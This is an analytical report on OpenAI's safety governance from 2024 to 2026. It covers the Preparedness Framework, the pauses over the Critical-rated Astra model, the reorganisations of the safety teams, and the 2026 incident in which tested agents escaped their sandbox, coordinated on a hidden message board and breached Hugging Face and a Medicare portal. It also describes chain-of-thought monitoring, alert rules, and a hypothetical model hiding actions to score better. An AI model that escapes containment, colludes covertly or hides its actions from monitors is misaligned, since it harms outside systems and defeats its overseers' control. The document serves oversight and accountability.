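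The following spring, GPT-4o became one of the first major models to go through the new procedure. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests into one week to launch in May, and that staff had sent invitations to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Its sources were three unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the Preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the schedule had been too tight and the company was rethinking how it ran the tests.

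The critics and the company largely agree about the one-week testing schedule for GPT-4o but disagree about whether it did any harm. GPT-4o did not turn out to have catastrophic abilities. Such a schedule would be dangerous with a model that did, because a test team that found a worrying result on the fifth day would have two days to repeat it, write it up and persuade the SAG, while the rest of the company prepared for the launch. It is not publicly known what the SAG recommended on GPT-4o or whether the board saw the recommendation before the launch.

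### The pauses and the withheld model of 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, its upcoming flagship model, until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Tests had suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The pause also came weeks after another unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during a test in July.

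Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for models it was preparing for release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI says it started that run on 28 August. The safety measures took computing power as well as time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI made its new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on the most capable models.

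On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation. Two days later, AFP reported that OpenAI was beginning to release it to selected customers.

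OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" if a model became Critical in cybersecurity, until it had specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. OpenAI also wrote that it would "expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". The August pause fits the first rule fairly well, and OpenAI's September announcement had a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. But OpenAI did not update the framework before a model reached that level. It had only said, on 18 August, that it was rewriting it.

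OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise, and it could fairly argue that it needed to see a Critical model to know how to protect one. But the reason to set such standards early is that nobody yet has a particular launch to defend. Astra was two days from its first customers when OpenAI announced the designation, so the people who judged whether its safeguards were adequate knew how much a stricter standard would disrupt the launch.

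OpenAI stopped work again later that month, after a research model in training used a network configuration mistake on 20 September to get limited access to the internet. The company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

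Under the written procedure, the SAG should have reviewed the evidence on Astra's abilities and safeguards, and Altman or his delegate should have made the decision to release it. It is not publicly clear whether this happened. OpenAI announced the designation, the pauses and the shelved release as company decisions. In August its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the new measures to reporters, and Axios's account mentioned neither the SAG nor the SSC. Either body may still have played a large part in private.

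The pauses are still good evidence that OpenAI is willing to give up weeks of training and a planned release, which its critics in 2024 doubted it would do. Some of the pressure came from outside, though Axios reported that OpenAI insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

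The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether anyone can stop a release that the chief executive wants. Nobody has reported that Altman opposed them. If he agreed with the safety staff, the pauses would have happened even without the SAG and the SSC. A better test would be a case in which the SAG advised against a release, Altman disagreed, and the directors had to choose.

Such a case may arise soon. In November 2026, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were questioning whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some wondered whether to keep training more capable models before safety methods improve. The report relied on unnamed sources, and researchers' doubts are not a formal recommendation, but such doubts should be raised with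 the SAG.

### The November 2026 account of safety reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages that the company's models now go through. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model in isolated computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally outside customers get access. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

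This corrects a weakness in the older procedure, which concentrated on release. The 2025 rules covered some systems that only employees would use and allowed the company to examine a model during development, but a planned deployment was the usual trigger for a review. Models can do damage well before release. IT之家 reports that during the internal stage, employees can let a model use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems.

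OpenAI is less definite about who conducts these reviews. It writes that "Our determinations may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group (SAG)" and overseen by the SSC. In the 2025 framework, staff submit a report on every covered model to the SAG, which "reviews the Capabilities Report and decides on next steps". The new sentence does not commit OpenAI to a SAG review, and the "may" seems to apply to the SSC's oversight as well. The phrase "reviewed with" also suggests that somebody else reaches the determination first and then discusses it with the group.

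OpenAI's sentence applies "may" to all three stages, including the one in which customers get the model. The wording could still be harmless, because the new account also covers research and internal use, where teams make many small decisions about models that will never leave the company. No committee could examine them all, so "may" could mean that the important ones go to the SAG. The 2025 framework would still require the SAG's review before a release.

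Suppose a research team wants to give 3,000 employees access to a new model. A reviewer finds that the model sometimes ignores instructions to stay out of certain folders, decides that monitoring will catch this, and approves the request. If referral is optional, the SAG hears about the problem only if the reviewer or a colleague thinks it is serious enough, even though the SAG exists to check that judgement.

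OpenAI has meanwhile become much better at physically stopping a model. IT之家 reports that the company has built a system called Control Room, which can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own stop mechanism. It would also be worth publishing how many people may give the order, and whether a safety researcher can do so against the wishes of the team that owns the training run.

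The rewritten Preparedness Framework could settle these questions, but it does not seem to have appeared by late November 2026. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. OpenAI's September post on Astra still linked to the announcement of the existing one, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). On 16 November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework as using the automated tests and deeper expert assessments found in the 2025 version.

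In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a full argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to make the practice official.

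A safety case needs a reviewer who can reject it. The operator of a nuclear plant has to convince a regulator, who does not work for the operator and loses nothing if the plant opens late. If OpenAI keeps its 2025 rules, its staff would write the safety case, the SAG would comment on it, and the chief executive would decide whether to accept it.

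## How OpenAI's safety teams were reorganised

The staff who write OpenAI's safety reports have changed managers several times since the company disbanded Superalignment in May 2024. OpenAI has dissolved two more teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and has put its safety staff under the executive who runs research. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the changes weakened safety work, because a reorganisation can take away a team's independence while giving its members more influence over the models.

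### Preparedness under its first two heads

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before the public could use them. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor. In July 2024 the company told staff that he would take a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning. A person who saw the announcement told The Information, a technology news site, that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

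The Preparedness team kept its name and task, but it may have lost much of its influence. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that one opinion is right, Preparedness depended on its leader's standing much as Superalignment had depended on Sutskever's, and a successor might not have the same standing.

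The successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare AI team. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, with separate groups for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over all the governance.

OpenAI had spread this work across teams more than a year before the dispute of 2026, and in 2025 it divided the work by task. One group measures a model's skill at hacking and another builds the protections against it, so somebody has to make sure that the protections match the measurements. One former employee described safety procedures at OpenAI as "very siloed" and told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

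### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team worked on how OpenAI and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, and that he wanted to continue his work with fewer constraints. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI.

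Brundage's complaint about publishing concerns a kind of independence that a team can't gain by reporting to a different manager in the same company. A company has legitimate reasons to review its researchers' papers, which can reveal trade secrets or dangerous information. But a team that studies whether its employer is ready for AGI will sometimes conclude that it isn't, and the employer then decides whether the team may publish that conclusion.

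OpenAI disbanded the team when he left. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reported that the team's economists moved to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others went to various teams. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* adds that some projects passed to Mission Alignment. Unlike the economic research, work on whether OpenAI itself was ready had no obvious new place in the company, and it is awkward for a researcher to pursue that question alone in a department with other priorities.

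Altman had announced Mission Alignment only a month earlier, on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Any AGI Readiness projects still running there had to move for a second time within a year and a half. Achiam left OpenAI that summer.

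Mission Alignment was a group of seven that promoted OpenAI's mission, whereas Superalignment was a laboratory team promised a fifth of the company's compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) therefore overstates the loss when it calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, has said that other teams now do some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. He listed separate teams for Preparedness, alignment, model policy and "safety systems", the last of which works on guardrails and evaluations. The reported account does not specify which research nobody continued.

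### Safety moves under research

In March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. He wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, according to Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety and Greg Brockman, the president, took over security, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post based on the same report. The post is a weak source, but Chen announced the next change, which is consistent with its account.

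In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving. Zeff, who first reported the news for Wired, saw a memo in which Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint's commentary on the memo.

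In the memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen argued that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web cites unnamed critics who reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product.

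A dispute over chips illustrates the critics' point. A research group might want 2,000 chips for the last two weeks of a training run while the safety team wants the same chips to repeat a worrying test. If safety reports to the chief executive and research to the chief research officer, the two teams have to take their disagreement to the chief executive. Once safety also reports to the chief research officer, he can settle it himself. And if one vice president runs both groups, she can settle it before either of her superiors knows about it.

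At OpenAI, the lowest manager with authority over both sides was Altman until March, then Chen. Since July it has been Glaese for the research groups she runs. The same applies to the safety budget. A chief executive who funds two departments must at least decide to give one of them less. In a merged department, many small refusals can reduce safety funding just as much without anyone above the department deciding to cut it.

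Settling disputes lower down has advantages. Glaese has led alignment research and probably understands a worrying test result better than Altman does, and she can act on it the same afternoon. Reporting to Altman didn't shield the safety teams from commercial pressure either, since he is responsible for the company's revenue. Chen's job also combines safety and commercial work, as OpenAI (2025) gave him the task of pushing "the frontier in capability and safety" and of tightly integrating research with product development.

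The main drawback is that fewer disagreements reach the chief executive and the directors through the reporting line, so the two depend more on the SAG to hear about them. The July memo is not reported to have changed the SAG's procedure. Agarwal, who chaired the SAG in 2025, also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), although her one-year term as chair may have ended by then.

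### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of Preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company. About five months later he had a narrower job, studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

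The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July (summarised in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

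OpenAI then disputed the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". ETV Bharat received the same statement for its article *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). When The Next Web added the denial to its own article, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

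The newspaper and the company both say that the work continues and that senior people are each responsible for one subject. Neither names anyone below Jain who is responsible for catastrophic risks as a whole, as Scandinaro had been. The three subjects in OpenAI's statement are the three its Preparedness Framework covers, so each still appears to have someone responsible for it.

People still disagree about whether the leads and their staff remain a team. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since three groups with one manager can be called a team or a department. The answer would be clearer if it were known whether Preparedness still has its own budget, a list of members, and regular meetings where the leads compare their results.

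OpenAI's statement weakens one criticism in The Next Web's original article, which said that the judgement about dangerous models now lay with people inside the teams shipping the product. If the leads report to Jain, they belong to the safety organisation, though that organisation is itself part of research. Jain would then be the first person in the reporting line who sees all three subjects, with Glaese and Chen above her.

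Somebody needs to see all three, because separate results can add up to a danger that none shows alone. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a new model can steal passwords for rented computers, and the self-improvement lead finds that it can run training experiments without help. Each result falls just short of the "High" threshold, so each lead reports that his subject is fine. But a model with both abilities might obtain chips and use them to train another model.

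Jain or the SAG could notice this, but the comparison is only one of Jain's several duties, whereas it was a central part of the job for a head of Preparedness. Jain also heads safety systems, whose guardrails the leads may have to judge, so she manages both the people who build the guardrails and the people who check them.

### One central team, or safety staff in the research teams

With a central team, one person makes the overall judgement about a model, so regulators, directors and colleagues know whom to question if it is wrong. Team members can also write an unwelcome report without depending on the head of a training run for their next promotion. The Next Web, though critical of OpenAI, acknowledges a known weakness of central teams, which is that warnings may reach the team and go no further, and the people who write the assessments are not those who know the models best.

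Safety researchers who sit with a research team can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. For example, during a twelve-week training run, a model might learn to hide some of its actions because it gets higher scores when its logs look tidy. A safety researcher on the team could spot this in the second week and get the scoring changed in a day. A central team that first receives the finished model would have to ask for weeks of retraining, just when the company wants to launch. The disadvantage of sitting with the team is that a researcher who thinks the run should stop altogether has to tell the person who writes her performance review.

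A company can have these benefits together, because it can decide where people work separately from whom they report to. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP created a central safety division and placed its specialists inside the operating businesses, where they still reported to that division. An AI company could likewise put safety researchers in every training team and have a head of safety outside research decide their pay, promotion and compute.

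Chen's reasons are a good argument for the first half of that arrangement, but a weaker one for giving safety and research the same boss. The best reply on his behalf is that a shared boss can order a research team to act on a safety finding, whereas colleagues from another department can only try to persuade it.

### What evidence would decide between them

Some of the obvious measures would not help, because both sides predict the same result.

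| What to measure | If early involvement makes models safer | If lost independence makes them more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| When safety staff first test a new model | Earlier | Possibly earlier too |
| Objections that reach the SAG or the board | Fewer, because teams fix problems first | Fewer, because managers settle them lower down |
| Serious problems that outsiders find after release | Fewer | As many as before, or more |
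| OpenAI's test results when outsiders repeat the tests | They hold up | They prove too favourable |

The last two rows are the useful ones, and they require outsiders with good access to the models. Even then, one company's figures before and after a reorganisation would be hard to interpret, since its newer models may be more dangerous simply because they are more capable.

OpenAI's record in 2026 offers some support to each side. After the disputed change, the company slowed work on Astra in August and declared the model Critical in September, so the new structure did not stop it from making its most serious finding to date. But the attack on Hugging Face had already caused widespread alarm by then, and OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. The attack is no better as evidence for a central team, because it happened before Preparedness was supposedly disbanded.

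The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a better-documented case. The board that investigated it found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. During the flight, engineers had suspected damage to the wing and asked for pictures, but managers did not obtain them. The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule.

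At NASA, people close to the work noticed the danger early, as advocates of integration would expect, but they could not save the crew because they lacked the power to make managers act. This supports a separate budget and reporting line. But it is only one disaster, and investigators rarely write reports about accidents that an engineer inside a project team prevented.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and left in October 2026, wants AI companies to learn from experts in such industries. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in The Atlantic, in which he argues that AI companies are deploying AI with far less redundancy than a nuclear plant has. For safety teams, redundancy would mean paying both for researchers inside each training team to look for problems early and for a separate group to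 test the model again before release, with chips that the head of research could not take away.

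## Warnings before the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without authorisation. An internal team had noticed related behaviour in late May, and on-call staff had learned of it from a security alert on 27 June, but the tests continued. Two employees also say they had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests. They say the executives replied that the tests had to move fast.

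Clearer rules about who must tell whom can help a company whose staff fail to pass warnings up to executives, but they don't help when an executive receives a warning and rejects it. OpenAI has admitted that it escalated the early signs badly and has announced new rules, but it has not admitted that executives overruled anyone.

### From the first sighting to the discovery

OpenAI published its account on 26 August in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer report, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

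| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent taking part in unauthorised messaging between agents, and agents using the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raises another alert, and responders find that agents have compromised an internal service | The security team opens an incident and closes the gaps it knows of; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
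| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affects OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity | Responders investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Responders find evidence that links the agents to Hugging Face's incident | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, then the public |

The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI first contacted the company four days later, asking as a possible victim.

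In the blog post, OpenAI blamed the incident partly on weaknesses in "how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" and conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses the milder "could have". The blog post is the more useful admission because in it OpenAI accepts that somebody ought to have acted.

The sighting in late May seems to have been a warning that did not reach the right people. OpenAI writes that the existence of the agents' messages, and their significance, "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. It doesn't say which team saw the messages or whom that team told, if anyone. The team may have reported them to a manager who thought they were unimportant, or it may have told nobody. Training managers would fix the first problem, and making reports compulsory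 would fix the second.

The 27 June alert is harder to explain as a lost message. The responders learned that day that the agents were using an improvised message board, but eight days later the leaders of the response still did not know the board existed. By then at least two groups inside OpenAI had seen it, including one that was part of the company's incident response.

The on-call staff also judged that the test could continue. They had some reason to, since some hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability and the agents were supposed to be in a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a company tests a model. The staff may also have been overloaded. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs many evaluations at once, and that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. The Decoder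 also reports that an unnamed OpenAI employee told TIME, "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try ..."

On 5 July the security team patched the hole and carried on, which was the normal response if breakouts were a familiar nuisance. It treated the episode as a software fault. An alignment researcher might instead have asked why the agents kept looking for ways out, and whether they would look again once the team had closed the known ones. The agents did look again, within days. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

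OpenAI's reporting lines may have made this harder. Since the changes of March 2026, security had reportedly answered to Greg Brockman and safety to Mark Chen, so the two departments probably shared no manager below Sam Altman. OpenAI has not blamed the reporting lines, and people in different departments can talk to each other. But to do that on 5 July, somebody in security would have had to know that there was a question for the alignment researchers, and the leaders of the response did not know there was one.

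Outsiders have had little chance to check the accounts of the sighting in May and the decision of 27 June. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to analyse only the events of the incident between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its own processes shaped the response.

### The employees who warned about monitoring

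On 29 September 2026, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in the New York Times that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack. The reporters had seen emails in which the employees worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests needed to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. DT Next also published the full article, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

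The executives read and answered the warning but overruled it, citing the release schedule. This suggests that the people weighing the concern were also responsible for launching on time, which is the conflict of interest that a separate reporting line for safety staff is meant to avoid.

Because of the emails, this account doesn't rest on memory alone, which makes it stronger evidence than most of what former employees have told journalists about OpenAI. But the Times did not name the executives or give the date of the emails, and it is unclear whether the employees were worried about the particular tests that led to the attack. Both employees stayed anonymous because they were not authorized to speak publicly. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses.

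Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. The Times does not report that he disputed the emails. His point about internal channels does not address the complaint, because the two employees had already reached top executives without such a channel.

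OpenAI's own account shows that the two employees were right about a gap in monitoring. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. It used them on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the monitors available when the employees wrote their warning would have done as well.

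OpenAI had more reason than usual to watch this test closely, because it measured how well the models could break into computer systems and the company had deliberately reduced the usual safeguards to find out how much the models could do. The executives might answer that monitoring takes computing power and engineers' time, and that it seemed less necessary in a sealed environment.

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, drew a much harsher conclusion. He wrote that OpenAI should replace its management, and that its board should be liable if it does nothing. His conclusion goes well beyond the evidence about the board, since the Times did not report that any director had seen the emails. If the directors never heard of the warning, they cannot have overruled it, although it would be fair to ask them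 why they didn't hear of it.

A month later, members of Congress repeated the claim about the two employees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on a letter of 29 October from twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, who wrote mainly about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. They cited the Times for the claim, so their letter adds no independent evidence. They also complained that OpenAI had replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning the warnings, and asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

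People outside OpenAI describe similar trouble getting a warning through. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst there, told the Times that the report languished in OpenAI's official programme for such reports until he contacted friends at the company and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. A stranger with an equally serious finding would not have had those contacts.

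### Complaints about security since 2022

In November 2026, Reuters reported that staff complaints about security at OpenAI dated back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Its article, which The Indian Express carried, relied on five people familiar with the matter. They said employees had taken their concerns to OpenAI's top leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

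Most of these warnings were about theft by outsiders, including foreign governments. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about the risk of Chinese infiltration. He shared it with some directors after a hacker broke into the company and took details of its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

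Three of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which it tests new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security holes. The three worried about attackers getting in, but an agent trying to get out can use the same kind of hole. Their complaint is therefore closer than the 2023 warnings about Chinese spies to a warning that OpenAI's own agents would attack another company in 2026.

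OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. According to one source, the senior executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security in August.

Hindsight is a problem with all such accounts. A company with thousands of employees gets warnings about many things, and after a disaster journalists look for the ones that came true. To judge the executives fairly, one would need to know how many similar warnings they received in those years, how many they acted on, and how many proved groundless. Even so, Reuters' sources said the complaints reached the board as well as the executives over several years, so a shortage of ways to report them can't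 be the whole explanation.

### How long outsiders waited to hear

When an AI system breaks into somebody else's computers, the company that runs it also has to warn the owners, who cannot change their passwords or search their records until they know. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the connection. But Hugging Face had already announced the incident, so OpenAI knew whom to call and had little to gain by waiting.

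OpenAI was slower to tell the Australian government. Its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI learned of this at least a month later, in August, and told the government on 10 September, between ten days and about six weeks after learning of it.

The delay before August may have been a failure of detection, like the one at Hugging Face. That does not explain the delay afterwards, because people at OpenAI knew about the access and the portal's owner did not. They may have had good reasons to wait. OpenAI was investigating about a dozen incidents, by the Times's count, and a company should find out what happened before it alarms a government. But it could have sent a short notice first and the details later. It had also announced on 26 August that it would clarify who decides when to notify affected parties, yet the Australian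 government did not hear about the access until fifteen days later.

Anthropic's delay looks longer, but the public dates show less about it. Its incidents dated from April, and it disclosed them on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) places the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have led both companies to review their old test records, but the timing alone does not prove it.

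The Times wrote that the systems of Google, Meta and Anthropic had attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. If that is right, at least some of Anthropic's three months passed before anyone there knew there was something to disclose. When Anthropic's staff first recognised an attack matters more than either of the public dates. If they recognised it in late July, Anthropic disclosed it promptly but has a monitoring problem. If they recognised it in May, somebody decided to keep quiet for two months, and better monitoring would not fix that.

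### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company says it will define which behaviours staff must escalate and which teams must respond. It has also promised to decide who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

The most specific part is the rule for alerts, which sets two 30-minute limits. OpenAI's monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, such as the breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to confirm the alert is a false positive, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of concerning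 activity, even if everyone follows the rule.

Pausing is still manual. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote only that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages do not respond, although Fortune (2026) described an automatic pause in early September. Fortune also reports that Anthropic says it has built a similar alert tool.

Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the test unless somebody shows that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The responders in June could not have shown that the alert was false, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also plans to list unauthorised coordination between agents among the behaviours that trigger escalation. Whether the June alert would have counted as severe depends on how OpenAI ranks such behaviours.

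The rule would have helped less with the sighting in late May, which came from people rather than a monitor. OpenAI says its procedure will also cover misbehaviour that employees notice, but the 30-minute limits apply to automated alerts. A researcher who sees something odd still has to decide that it is worth reporting, and her manager has to agree. It could help to require that any sighting of an agent using the internet without permission go to the security team the same day, whatever the researcher's manager thinks.

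It is also unclear who decides when the people OpenAI pages disagree. OpenAI pages safety, security and research staff, and the researchers may need the run to finish. A researcher might say, 20 minutes after a page, that the agent has only found a harmless fault in the test, while a security engineer is not convinced. The technical report requires staff to "conclusively determine" that the flag is false, which favours the engineer. OpenAI would support her more clearly by stating that anyone it pages can pause a run, and that nobody on the team that owns the run can reverse the pause alone.

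Restarting needs at least as much care. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. It has not named the person who approved the restart. It has promised to define which position will hold this power in future, but has not yet done so. A pause delays work by a few hours and is easy to undo, so a junior engineer can safely have the right to order one. A restart is riskier and should probably require the agreement of someone outside the research team who has read the reports of earlier sightings.

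After the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced in its first disclosure that the board's SSC was overseeing the review. The company later wrote that its established safety governance, which includes the SSC and the staff's SAG, had reviewed the repairs. It does not report that either body had heard of the agents' behaviour in May or June. The new procedure could require staff to tell the SAG about every severe alert, including those they decide are false, so that the SAG could notice a pattern that no single responder can see.

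### What the monitoring costs and how fast it works

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models of Astra's class, it also monitors every other use that involves tools. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the new controls would add an average of 20% to the compute needed for parts of training.

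The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives OpenAI's more exact wording as "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than updating it. If a training run uses 1,000 chips for the model to attempt tasks and 500 to update it, monitoring would need about 200 more chips, or 13% of the original 1,500. OpenAI did not state what share of its total compute it monitors, so the figure can't be converted into a share of the company's budget.

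A cost of this size explains why a company in a hurry might monitor only some of its work. It also gives research managers a standing reason to ask for exceptions. If the requirement lapses for a type of test that managers consider safe, the gap that the two employees complained about will reopen. So it would be useful for OpenAI to publish the share of its tests it monitors.

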